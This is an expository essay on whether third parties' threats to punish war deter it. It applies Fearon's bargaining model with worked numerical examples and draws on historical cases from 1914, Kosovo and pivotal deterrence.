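# Threats by third parties to punish war, and whether they deter it

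## Why agents fight, and what a third party's threat can change

A war between two states often harms others too. It can close a neighbour's trade routes, drive refugees over its border or ruin its ally. The neighbour therefore has a reason to threaten both sides with punishment if they fight, hoping that the threat alone will keep the peace. Most research on such threats concerns states and armed groups, and much of it relies on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

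In July 1914 Austria-Hungary was preparing to crush Serbia, and Russia, Austria's rival in the Balkans, stood to lose from it. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who had secretly endorsed the Austrian plan. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) quotes a cable the German secretary of state had sent three days earlier: "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The Russian threat was sincere, and the First World War followed.

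Russia was a *third party* here, an agent outside a dispute that can act on those inside it. The *spillover cost* is the loss that a war between two others causes a third party. A *penalty* is a loss that the third party threatens to impose on a side if that side fights, as Russia threatened Austria. A *rescue* is aid that lowers a side's cost of fighting, such as supplies for Serbia. One army can serve as both a penalty and a rescue, so real cases are hard to classify. A threat is *credible* if the threatener would want to carry it out once someone has defied it, or could no longer avoid doing so.

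### The bargaining model of war

Fearon treats war as a failed bargain. Two sides, A and B, dispute a river valley that is worth 1 to each and can be split at any point. In peace, A holds a share x and B holds the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole valley with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Each side bears a cost, cA or cB, whoever wins. A cost of 0.1 is a loss equal to a tenth of what the valley is worth to that side, so the same damage is a smaller cost to a side that values the valley more.

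On average, war brings A the amount p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which is p − cA. A does better under any peace that gives it more than that. War brings B, on average, 1 − p − cB. B does better under peace if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, and that is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + cB. So both sides prefer peace to war for every x in the interval

p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the total that the two sides would burn by fighting.

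If p = 0.5 and each side's costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each side, or 0.8 in total, out of a prize worth 1. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war for both. In Fearon's own example, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. An uneven match moves the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win nine times in ten, with the same costs, the range runs from 0.8 to 1. A division inside that range gives B little, but still more than it could expect from a war.

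The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers especially strong. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side may prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. And the prize must be divisible. States can get around a seemingly indivisible prize, such as a throne, by paying each other money or linking it to another issue. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could logically cause war but doubts that it explains many wars.

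This makes war a puzzle. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. Each side's expectation of gaining by fighting doesn't explain the war, because a deal inside the range would have given each of them more. The lack of a world government to stop wars isn't a sufficient explanation either, because it doesn't show why two sides would pass up a settlement that spares them those losses.

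If the lack of an enforcer does not by itself explain a war, a third party's threat to punish war may not be enough by itself to prevent it. The threat has to affect whatever kept the two sides from finding or keeping a bargain.

### What blocks the bargain

Fearon gives two main explanations for why agents fight. One is that a side has *private information*, something relevant to the dispute that the other side does not know, and a reason to lie about it.

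Suppose A makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war. If A knows B's cost of fighting, it demands exactly p + cB, the most B will accept, and nobody fights. Now suppose A does not know B's cost, which is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, while p is 0.5 and A's own cost is 0.1. A can demand 0.55, which either kind of B would accept, or 0.8, which only the high-cost B would accept. The higher demand gives A 0.8 half the time and a war worth 0.4 to it the other half, for an average of 0.6. That is more than 0.55, so a rational A demands 0.8, and half the time there is a war even though both sides would have preferred some peaceful deal.

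If B tells A that war would hurt it little, A has no reason to believe it, because a B that dreads war also gains by saying so. Fearon proves that in this game, if B can say anything without penalty and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces. Russia's warning in 1914 had this problem, because German leaders knew that Russia would have issued it whether or not it meant to fight. Signals that carry some burden or risk, such as mobilising troops or signing a treaty of alliance, are more convincing because a bluffer would hesitate to send them. They can also make war more likely, since mobilisation is convincing partly because of the danger it creates.

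Sides can misjudge strength as well as will. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty. Together, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100%, and a gap like that can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Japan had better intelligence and a better sense of its own army, but it could not prove its chances to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

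Fearon's other answer is the *inability to commit*. Both sides may know everything and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and only 0.35 if B does, and each side's cost is still 0.1. A will give up a surprise attack only if its share is at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. B will give up its own only if A's share is at most 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. No division satisfies both conditions, so even when both sides would prefer a deal to war, at least one of them would gain by breaking it with a surprise attack.

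A shift in power over time creates the same problem. If A is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more next year, and it cannot commit today not to do so. B may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, B fears a future attack less than the peace it will have to accept later. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way, since Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given Iraq leverage over a country that depended on it.

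This list omits what Clifton calls *miscoordination*, where rational agents miss an efficient outcome that their incentives allow. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton points out that Fearon assumes the two sides will settle on such an outcome whenever one is available. The essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) on conflict between artificial general intelligences, AI systems that match people across most kinds of work. The essay's argument applies to any agents that maximise expected value under uncertainty about one another.

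Clifton's central example is *incompatible commitments*. Before knowing what the other has done, each side binds itself to accept nothing less than a certain share and to punish the other for refusing. If both demand 0.6 of the valley, neither can step back and they fight. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, analyzes a version in which each attempt at commitment succeeds with probability q. When the burden of an attempt is small enough, both sides make one, and war comes with probability q². At q = 0.5 that is one dispute in four, even though neither side has secrets about its strength or what it would lose in a war. The survey's historical example is the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. France and Britain built forts and sent expeditions to stake their claims, their forces clashed, and neither government could find a way to back down from a war it had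 not wanted.

These causes make war possible but not certain. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. If that is right, a threat can change only the odds of war, so a single war or a single peace is little evidence of whether the threat worked.

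### When a threat counts for anything

A threat must also be credible to change the odds of war. Suppose B insists on a division that leaves A with 0.3 of the valley. War is worth 0.4 to A, so A is inclined to attack. A third party, T, would lose 0.2 in a war and announces that it will cut off A's trade if one breaks out. The embargo would reduce A's payoff by 0.2 and T's by a further 0.05.

| What happens | A's result | T's result |
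|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 0.30 | 0 |
| A attacks, T does nothing | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| A attacks, T punishes | 0.20 | −0.25 |

If A believes the announcement, it keeps the peace, since 0.3 is better than 0.2. T never has to act, and neither of them could do better by changing its plan alone. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But if A did attack, T would already have lost 0.2 from the war, and punishing A would raise that loss to 0.25, so T would prefer not to punish. A can work this out in advance, so it attacks.

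A's reasoning follows a rule called *subgame perfection*. It accepts a plan only if every step would still be the best choice when the time came to take it, including steps that won't be reached if the plan works. One applies the rule by working backwards from the last move. In its research agenda on conflict and advanced AI, the Effective Altruism Foundation concludes that rational agents who play a threat game only once don't carry out threats of this kind, so the threats are not credible. The agenda also lists ways to make such threats credible, including a reputation for keeping one's word and a commitment that removes the option of backing down. People in experiments often punish at their own expense even without these.

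### What a third party can act on

In the model, a credible threat from T can change the cost of fighting, the chance of winning, or what each side knows.

Penalties act on cost. If T will impose kA on A and kB on B for fighting, the bargaining range becomes

p − cA − kA < x < p + cB + kB.

With penalties of 0.1 each, the range in the valley grows from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7. A penalty can also do the sheriff's job in the surprise-attack example, which had no stable division. If T takes 0.1 from whichever side strikes first, every division between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes stable. Rescuing B with aid that lowers its cost by 0.05 instead shrinks the original range to 0.4–0.55, because B has less to fear from a war. These ranges don't determine how often the sides will fight, since a side that sees its opponent's costs rise may ask for more.

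Arms and troops change the chance of winning. Suppose T equips B well enough to lower A's chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.4. The range is as wide as before, but it now runs from 0.3 to 0.5. If A held 0.55 of the valley under the old peace, B would now rather fight than let A keep that much. A can avoid the war by giving B some of the valley, provided A knows what has changed.

A may not know about T's promise to B. Fearon counts other states' intentions among the facts that one side can hold privately. Suppose T makes its promise in secret. A still believes its chance of winning is 0.5 and demands 0.6. B knows better and will concede no more than 0.5, so they fight even though there were divisions both could have accepted. Something similar happened in 1914, when the German chancellor hid how firmly Germany backed Austria, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests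 that this may be why the British foreign secretary saw only late in the crisis that a stronger warning was needed.

A third party can also give the sides better information, or make their ignorance matter less. If the only secret is how much each side dreads war, a mediator can propose that each take a share equal to its chance of winning. Baliga and Sjöström show that A and B both prefer this to fighting, however much each dreads war. But if the sides' strength is secret, and the costs of war are small compared with the uncertainty about who would win, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a weak side could always claim a strong side's share.

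Researchers disagree about how a third party's threats affect the risk of war. Some argue that threats of punishment deter war because they make fighting worse for both sides, which gives both more reason to settle. Others argue that expected intervention encourages fighting, because a side that counts on outside help will take risks it would otherwise avoid. Still others argue that the two sides adjust their demands to whatever the third party is likely to do, so the risk of war changes little.

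## What a war costs those outside it, and when they want it stopped

Many countries are exposed to wars that others fight. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) find that since 1870 a country has had a war on its own soil in about 6% of years, but has bordered a country with a war on its soil in about 20%. An outsider hurt by a war may still not want the war prevented, because it may also dislike the peace.

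### How the harm travels

Much of the harm to other countries comes through trade. A country at war produces less and has less to sell, so its customers abroad pay more or go without. Refugees cross the border and need food and shelter. Fighters and weapons cross it too, and in the 1990s the civil wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone helped sustain each other. Estimates of how much one civil war raises the risk of another in a neighbouring country vary several-fold, depending on whether the method accounts for lasting differences between countries. Investors may also avoid the whole region. The Wilson Center's summary of a talk by the economist Todd Sandler lists diverted investment among the harms to neighbours, alongside refugees, disrupted trade and instability.

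A war can also destroy things that outsiders use, such as a port or a pipeline, which hurts them whichever side wins. It can leave the winner stronger too, and how much a neighbour minds that depends on who the winner is.

### How large the losses are

*Collateral Damage* (Glick and Taylor 2010) measured how war affects the trade of neutral countries as well as belligerents, using data on trade between pairs of countries going back to 1870. It compared trade during and after wars with the predictions of a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries trade from features such as their size and the distance between them. After correcting for the possibility that weak trade leads to war, it found large and lasting effects on trade and national income.

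Federle and colleagues use data on 60 countries from 1870 to 2023 to compare each country's output in the eight years after a war starts with its own earlier trend. When a war's casualties equal 2% of the population of the country where it is fought, that country's output falls by almost 10% and its prices rise by about 20%. An outsider whose imports from that country had been worth 3% of its own GDP loses about 2% of its output. For comparison, Germany's imports from France came to about 2% of German GDP in 2023. Outsiders that have negligible trade with the country and share no border with it seem largely unaffected.

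Stock markets in countries that border the fighting do worse than trade losses alone would explain, and there is some evidence that these countries spend more on their armies, presumably because they fear that the war will reach them.

These numbers depend on how they are estimated. An earlier draft under the same title, by Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024), put the loss in neighbouring countries at more than 10% of output over five years. This doesn't contradict the 2% figure, because neighbours and close trading partners are different groups, but the gap is a good reason not to assume a 2% loss everywhere. Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, adds that most earlier knowledge of war's costs came from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States, and so was skewed towards rich countries.

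A slump can both start a civil war and hurt the country's trading partners, so the war may not be what caused the partners' losses. Federle and colleagues found that growth was already weak before civil and colonial wars, and that past growth helped to predict them. If growth had no bearing on those wars, a link that strong would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. For wars between states, they read historical accounts of how each one began and dropped six in which short-run economic trouble seemed to matter, including the Falklands War of 1982. When they ran the same test on the remaining wars, the figure was 60%, which is no evidence of a link. Those wars also gave nearly the same estimates of the losses as the full sample.

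So the causal claim is fairly strong for wars between states and weak for civil wars. Even for wars between states, the tests cover only past growth, and a government may attack because it expects its economy to fall behind, which records of past output wouldn't show. The method also doesn't remove the effects of worldwide shocks that happen to arrive in the same year as a war. This problem seems smaller, because the results hold when the two world wars are excluded, and a worldwide slump wouldn't mainly hurt the countries that traded with the war site.

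Most research on what civil wars cost other countries has looked at economic growth nearby. Murdoch and Sandler (2002), in *Economic Growth, Civil Wars, and Spatial Spillovers*, found significant damage to growth in neighbouring countries. They couldn't trace it to migration, lost skills or lower investment, and attributed it to influences specific to each country, which leaves its route largely unexplained. Murdoch and Sandler (2004), in *Civil Wars and Economic Growth*, compared three measures of nearness in data from 1961 to 1995: whether two countries share a border, the length of that border, and the distance between their closest points. Distance was generally the most accurate measure, so a country can suffer from a war that it doesn't border.

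Murdoch and Sandler (2002) found that the damage spread less widely in Africa than in Asia and Latin America. In the talk at the Wilson Center, Sandler nevertheless concluded that a civil war in Africa hurts the neighbours more than the country fighting it. Both could be true if the damage is severe but limited to nearby countries. All of these estimates concern civil wars, though, and part of the measured damage could come from a slump that began before the war.

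### When an outsider wants peace

In the bargaining model of war, A and B each weigh their own cost of fighting. The spillover cost, e, falls on T, and nothing makes A or B take it into account. T may therefore lose heavily from a war that A and B consider worth the risk, which is its basic reason to interfere. But a war over the river valley also decides who will own it, and T may care about that.

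Suppose T's ideal division gives A a share z of the valley. If A holds a different share, T loses w times the difference between that share and z. The number w measures how much T cares about the division, and it has to be in the same units as e, such as percentages of T's yearly output.

Peace at x costs T w × |x − z|, where the bars mean the distance between x and z. War gives the whole valley to the winner. If A wins, which happens with probability p, the result is 1 − z away from T's ideal. If B wins, it is z away. T's stake in peace is what it expects to lose from war minus what it loses under peace:

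stake = e + w × [p(1 − z) + (1 − p)z − |x − z|].

T wants peace if the stake is positive and war if it is negative.

In a dispute where p = 0.5 and the valley is split evenly (x = 0.5), peace gives a moderate (z = 0.5) exactly what it wants, and victory by either side would move the division half the valley away from that. The moderate's stake is e + 0.5w, or e + 0.25 when w = 0.5, so it would want peace even if the war did it no direct harm. A neighbour that fears a strong winner is a moderate in this sense, because it doesn't want either side to hold the whole valley, though it may not mind which side wins.

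Now take a partisan of A, with z = 1 and w = 0.5. A would win a war with probability 0.7 but holds only 0.4 of the valley under the peace. The partisan therefore loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 in peace. In a war, it loses 0.5 if B wins and nothing if A wins, an average of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Before spillovers, it is 0.15 better off with war, so it wants war if e is below 0.15. If e is 0.1, for example, it prefers war even though the spillovers harm it.

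The same dispute looks quite different to other outsiders who care just as much about it:

| T's ideal share for A | Loss under peace | Average loss from the division after a war | When T wants war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (partisan of A) | 0.30 | 0.15 | if e is below 0.15 |
| 0.8 (leans to A) | 0.20 | 0.19 | if e is below 0.01 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 0.05 | 0.25 | only if it profits from the fighting |
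| 0 (partisan of B) | 0.20 | 0.35 | only if it profits from the fighting |

An outsider that only leans toward A has almost no desire for war, because a victory for A would go further than the outsider wants and a victory for B would be a disaster for it.

For a full partisan of A, the formula reduces to e − w(p − x). The partisan wants war when p − x, the amount by which A's chance of winning exceeds its present share, is larger than e/w. A itself wants war when p − x is larger than cA, so a partisan that loses little from the war can want it when A does not. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7, its share under peace is 0.65 and its cost of fighting is 0.1. War is worth 0.6 to A, so A prefers peace. A partisan with w = 0.5 and a spillover cost of 0.01 gains 0.025 from the expected change in the division and loses 0.01, so it would like A to fight.

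Partisans can also be the firmest opponents of a war. In July 1914, Russia wanted to keep Serbia out of Austrian hands. Suppose Austria-Hungary (A) would have beaten an unaided Serbia (B) nine times in ten, but had only a tenth of what it wanted under the existing peace. With z = 0 and w = 0.5, Russia's stake is e + 0.4, larger than that of the moderate above. These numbers are invented, but in general a partisan prefers peace when it gives its side more than that side could expect to win by force.

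The exact thresholds depend on two simplifying assumptions, that the winner of a war takes everything and that T's loss grows in proportion to distance. If a victory would move the border only a little, the war would matter less to T, and e would count for more in its decision. If T's loss grew with the square of the distance, a complete defeat for its side would hurt a partisan much more, making it much less willing to gamble on war. The partisan in the table would then gain only 0.03 from war instead of 0.15.

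Some outsiders gain from the fighting. An oil exporter can charge more when a war shuts a rival's wells, and arms makers find new customers. Their e in the formula is then negative. The moderate with an even split would want war if it gained more than 0.25 from the fighting. There is little evidence that whole countries often profit this way. The 2024 draft reported that output could rise in very distant countries, but the published article finds little change in countries without trade links or a common border. Particular firms that profit are easier to find, and a government that listens to them may act as if the war cost the nation less than it does.

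The stake also limits what a threat is worth to T. A moderate with e = 0.2 and w = 0.5 has a stake of 0.45 when the valley is split evenly. A threat that cuts the risk of war from 50% to 30% is worth a fifth of that stake, or 0.09, minus the expected burden of punishing. T may also hope that another outsider will bear that burden.

### Neighbours who fear the winner or wait for it

So far T has had a fixed view of who should own the valley. A neighbour may have no such view and want as much land as it can get. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models a group of kingdoms like this. Each kingdom has resources and borders some of the others. A randomly chosen ruler can attack a neighbour or stay at peace. The winner of a war takes everything the loser had, and a winning attacker may attack again at once. The game ends when no ruler wants to attack.

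A kingdom with resources x beats one with resources y with probability

xᵞ / (xᵞ + yᵞ),

where γ sets how much size matters in war. If γ = 2, a kingdom with 3 units beats a kingdom with 1 unit nine times in ten. It can expect to end up with 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units, so fighting pays. If γ = 0.5, it wins only 63% of the time and expects about 2.5 units, so fighting costs it. War favours the rich when γ is above 1 and the poor when γ is below 1. Dziubiński and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons push γ below 1, because they make the size of an army less important.

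Suppose three kingdoms have 1 unit each and all border on one another. With γ = 2, a ruler who attacks the other two in turn wins the first war half the time and the second four times in five, which gives a 40% chance of taking everything. If the ruler waits while the other two fight, the winner will be twice its size, and its chance falls to 20%. A war between neighbours therefore harms the third kingdom even if the fighting never reaches its territory. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that whenever γ is above 1 and at least three kingdoms remain, every ruler who gets the chance will attack rather than try to keep the peace, and will keep attacking until it has lost or conquered everyone. Even weak rulers do so, since their opponents will only get bigger. One of the paper's historical examples is Sparta, which in Thucydides' account went to war because it feared that Athens would become more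 dangerous with time.

With γ = 0.5 the advice is the opposite, because attacking the two neighbours in turn succeeds 29% of the time, while waiting to fight the winner of a war between them succeeds 41% of the time. Each ruler would therefore like the other two to fight.

The prospect of an outsider attacking the winner can keep the peace. Suppose three kingdoms lie in a row, the middle one with 1.2 units and each end one with 1, and γ is still 0.5. If one end kingdom attacked the middle and no other war followed, the attacker could expect 1.05 units, a small gain. But the kingdom at the other end would then attack the winner, because it could expect 1.29 units. With that second war included, the first attacker expects only 0.91, less than it already has, so it doesn't attack, and neither do the others. No kingdom has made a threat, and the one that deters the war would have profited from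 it.

The model by Dziubiński and colleagues probably exaggerates how often neighbours will fight. Its rulers can't settle a dispute by handing over land, and in the basic version a war destroys nothing. In the bargaining model's terms, cA and cB are zero and the bargaining range is a single point, so a deal avoids no loss. When Dziubiński and colleagues let each war destroy part of the resources, small losses change little and large ones stop the fighting. When losses are intermediate, a state can keep two richer neighbours from fighting each other only if it is poor and lies between them. This is how they explain buffer states. Their historical cases, such as the expansion of Rome, illustrate the theory but don't test it.

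Outsiders don't necessarily oppose a war that would harm them. The partisan of A can lose a tenth of the value of a valley and still want the fighting to start, and a kingdom that would be harmed by a war between its neighbours may respond by starting its own.

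## The case that threats of punishment deter war

An outsider that wants peace can threaten to penalize both sides if they go to war, which widens the bargaining range by the sum of the penalties, kA + kB. If A and B know everything about each other, the wider range doesn't make peace more likely, since they would have settled anyway. A just demands p + cB + kB instead of p + cB, and B agrees.

The extra room for a deal matters when the two sides misjudge their chances of winning. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning the river valley at 65%, and war would cost each of them 10% of the valley's value. Each then insists on at least 55% of the valley, so no division satisfies both. If each would also face a penalty of 10%, they insist on only 45%, and a deal becomes possible. In general, a deal exists if the two estimates exceed 100% by less than the total of the costs and penalties.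 The penalty needed can be large. Given how Russia and Japan each rated their chances in 1904, the costs and penalties would have had to total nearly half the value of what they were fighting over.

### How a penalty changes the demand

A may respond to a penalty on B by demanding more, and a harsher demand could bring back the danger that T was trying to remove. One way to check is to add penalties to Fearon's model of a single demand. The penalties and numbers used here are illustrative and don't come from Fearon.

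B's cost of fighting, c, is between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. B knows its cost, but A doesn't. T will take kA from A and kB from B if they fight, and both sides believe this.

If B accepts a demand of x, it keeps 1 − x. If it fights, it gets 1 − p − c − kB on average. So B fights when its cost is below a cutoff, d:

d = x − p − kB.

The chance of that is d/m, which means that A chooses the risk of war when it chooses its demand.

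A gets x if B accepts, and x is the same as p + kB + d. If B fights, A gets p − cA − kA. A refusal therefore costs A the difference between the two, d + cA + kA + kB. Now suppose A raises its demand by a tiny amount. It gains that amount if B still accepts, and the chance of this is 1 − d/m. But the increase also tips a few more kinds of B into fighting, and A loses the whole difference with each of them. A's best demand is the one at which the gain and the loss balance:

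1 − d/m = (d + cA + kA + kB) / m.

Solving this for d gives (m − cA − kA − kB)/2. It follows that

chance of war = (m − cA − kA − kB) / (2m),

A's demand = p + (m − cA + kB − kA) / 2.

Once the penalties add up to m − cA, the chance of war is zero, and larger penalties keep it there.

Take p = 0.5, m = 0.4 and cA = 0.1. The last two columns of the table average over peace and war.

| Penalties | Chance of war | A's demand | A's average result | B's average result |
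|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 on each side | 12.5% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 on A alone | 12.5% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 on B alone | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The total penalty determines how often A and B fight, and its split between them determines who gains from the peace. A penalty on A makes A more careful. A penalty on B has the same effect because it increases what A could collect from B peacefully, so A has more to lose if B refuses. When B faces a penalty of 0.2, every kind of B will accept a demand 0.2 larger than before, but A raises its demand by only 0.1, so B refuses less often.

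The result doesn't require every cost to be equally likely. Fearon's proof for the case without penalties covers a broad family of distributions, roughly those in which, as A's demand grows, a B that has accepted it so far becomes no less likely to go to war over the next small increase. Adding penalties to that proof replaces A's cost, cA, with cA + kA + kB, so a larger total makes war rarer throughout the family, unless A is already demanding the whole valley.

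T can gain from such a threat even if it has to punish A whenever the threat fails. The embargo in the earlier example reduces A's payoff by 0.2 and raises T's loss from a war from 0.2 to 0.25. But the threat also reduces the share of disputes that end in war from 37.5% to 12.5%, so T's average loss per dispute falls from 0.075 to about 0.03.

A weak threat may not be worth making, though. Penalties totalling 0.05 cut the chance of war from 37.5% to about 31%, but they also add to the losses from the wars that still happen, so the average loss that A and B suffer from fighting rises slightly. Doubt also weakens a threat. If both sides think that T will act only half the time, penalties of 0.2 count as 0.1, and A and B fight in 25% of disputes.

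### Other ways of bargaining

Leaders in real crises rarely make just one final demand; they also make counteroffers, send envoys or ask someone to arbitrate. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay prove results that hold for any bargaining procedure in which either side can always choose to fight. Their proofs use the *revelation principle*, which shows that for any outcome of any bargaining procedure, a simpler procedure reaches the same outcome by having each side report what it privately knows, with no reason to lie. If no procedure of this simpler kind guarantees peace, then no procedure does.

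Secret military strength can make it impossible to guarantee peace when both sides' losses from fighting would be small. Fey and Ramsay work out how large those combined losses must be for a guarantee to be possible. Suppose A's true chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and only B knows what it is. A expects to win half the time, while the strongest kind of B knows that A would win only 30% of the time. The threshold is the difference, 0.2. If each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, their combined loss of 0.1 is below the threshold, so no diplomacy can rule out war.

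A penalty of 0.05 on each side closes the gap. War is now worth 0.4 to A and at most 0.6 to B, so a mediator can propose that division and neither side gains by fighting. If A instead makes a single final demand, the costs and penalties have to reach 0.4 before A will choose a demand that every kind of B accepts. A much smaller threat is therefore enough if someone is also mediating.

Fey and Ramsay suggest that a third party could close the gap with a subsidy for peace. Both a subsidy and a penalty make peace more attractive relative to war, but T has to pay the subsidy every time the sides keep the peace, whereas it has to impose a penalty only when they fight. If both sides believe in the penalty and it is large enough to rule out war, T never has to impose it.

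### Punishing whoever started it

T might prefer to announce that it will punish whichever side starts the war. In the surprise-attack example, such a rule was enough to make a stable division possible. But to apply the rule, T has to decide who started the war.

In Fearon's version of the single demand, A seizes some territory and B then decides whether to fight for it. If T blames the side that fires first, B bears the whole penalty, and in the illustration A takes 0.75 of the valley. If T instead blames the side that upset the old division, A bears the penalty and takes only 0.55. T's choice of whom to blame decides who gets a fifth of the valley, but it doesn't change the likelihood of war.

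Uncertainty about which side T will blame doesn't make war more likely if A and B agree on the odds, because their expected penalties still add up to 0.2. But suppose each side thinks there is only a 25% chance that T will blame it, and each knows that the other thinks so. Each then expects a penalty of 0.05, and the chance of war rises from 12.5% to 25%.

Governments also try to influence whom third parties blame for a war. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Fearon cites, concluded that the German chancellor only pretended to go along with British peace proposals in July 1914, so that Britain would blame Russia for any war and stay out of it.

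### Pivotal deterrence

A third party strong enough to change who wins a war can threaten to take a side, instead of threatening an embargo or a fine. *Pivotal Deterrence* (Crawford 2003) studies powers that try to stop two rivals from attacking each other in this way. Bismarck kept Austria-Hungary and Russia from going to war this way in the 1870s, and the United States used the same approach in the 1960s, when its allies Greece and Turkey came close to fighting over Cyprus.

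The power in the middle, or *pivot*, can make two threats. Knopf (2006), in *Book Review by Jeffrey W. Knopf of Pivotal Deterrence*, explains that if a rival won't fight without the pivot's help, the pivot can restrain it by threatening to stay neutral. If a rival would fight as long as the pivot stayed neutral, the pivot must threaten to back the other side. Both rivals must also fear each other more than they fear the pivot, or neither will want its support.

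A threat against one rival can lead the other to expect support and attack. Suppose A and B each hold half of the valley, and war would do each of them damage equal to 0.1 of the valley's value. A would win with probability 0.7 if T stayed out, but only 0.3 if T joined B. If A is sure that T will stay out, it expects 0.6 from a war, more than the half it holds, so it attacks. B expects the same 0.6 and attacks if it is sure that T will join it.

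If both believe that T will join B with probability r and otherwise stay out, A expects 0.6 − 0.4r from a war and B expects 0.2 + 0.4r. When r is between 0.25 and 0.75, neither expects more than the half it already has, so neither attacks. This is why Crawford thinks the pivot should be ambiguous, although most writing on deterrence recommends clear commitments. In this example, a clear promise to help B only if A attacked would deter both sides even better, provided T could always tell who had attacked.

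Rivals exploit that weakness. Knopf describes a "blame game" in Crawford's cases, in which each side tries to provoke its opponent into escalating, hoping the pivot will blame the opponent and withhold support from it. Pivotal deterrence can then make a crisis worse.

The strategy also fails when a rival can find another ally. If that ally would raise B's chance of winning to 0.7, B can attack whatever T does. Crawford's main condition for success is that rivals have no such alternative, which helps to explain 1914, one of the two cases he counts as failures. The British foreign secretary left both France and Germany unsure what Britain would do. Crawford thinks this restrained them a little in the last days of the crisis, but both had other allies. The other failure was the American effort to keep India and Pakistan from fighting over Kashmir in the 1960s. Knopf finds the argument persuasive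 but complains that it offers leaders little advice for a crisis in which the conditions are already bad.

A cease-fire can break down when a threat restrains only one side, as in Kosovo. In October 1998, NATO threatened Serbia with air strikes, and Serbia agreed to withdraw or stand down most of its forces in the province, where the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) was leading an Albanian insurgency. Brookings' *Pivotal Deterrence and the Kosovo War* (2001) argues that the cease-fire broke down because NATO failed to deter the KLA as well as Serbia. It adds that Serb atrocities did not remove the need to deter the KLA.

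In the illustration with penalties, the risk of war was the same whether T punished one side or both, because a penalty harmed one side without helping the other. An embargo can come close to this, but air strikes on Serbia would also have helped the KLA to win.

South Asian Voices' *Maintaining Nuclear Peace through Third Parties* describes how Moeed Yusuf, a scholar at the U.S. Institute of Peace, later built on Crawford's idea in his theory of "brokered bargaining". In this theory, a third party takes the lead in managing a crisis between two regional nuclear powers.

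### How a bolder ally can deter an attack

A pivot holds both rivals back, whereas an alliance may make one of them more willing to fight. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) argue in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that this willingness can itself prevent war.

In Benson and colleagues' model, one challenger may threaten either of two countries. The two countries bargain over how much aid each will give the other in a war before anyone knows which of them the challenger will threaten, or how much a war would harm the victim. They needn't care about each other. Benson and colleagues compare the promise to insurance, and some treaties do specify how much aid each side owes, much as an insurance policy would. In 1656, for example, Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return.

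Call the challenger A, the country it threatens B, and the ally T. The steps are as follows:

1. A leaves B alone or threatens it. If A leaves B alone, nothing changes.
2. If A makes a threat, B gives up a fixed part of what it owns or fights.
3. If they fight, T pays B the promised aid, s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B owns the whole valley, worth 1, and A threatens to take half of it. A would win a war with probability 0.3 and suffer damage of 0.4 from fighting it. B's damage from fighting, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6, and only B knows it. B keeps 0.5 if it gives in and gets 0.7 − c + s on average if it fights, so it fights when c is below 0.2 + s.

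Without aid, B fights a third of the time. A war is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 to A, but two times in three A gets half the valley without a war. Threatening B is worth 0.3 to A on average, so A does it. If T promises B aid of more than 0.3, B will fight more than five times in six, and A would lose on average by threatening B. A therefore leaves B alone, so there is no war and T never has to send the aid.

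Two conditions have to hold for this to happen. A must prefer leaving B alone to a certain war, which means that its chance of winning must be smaller than its cost of fighting (p < cA). And A must find it worthwhile to threaten B when B has no ally, or there would be nothing to deter. If f is the chance that B fights without aid, this second condition is

f × (p − cA) + (1 − f) × (what B would give up) > 0.

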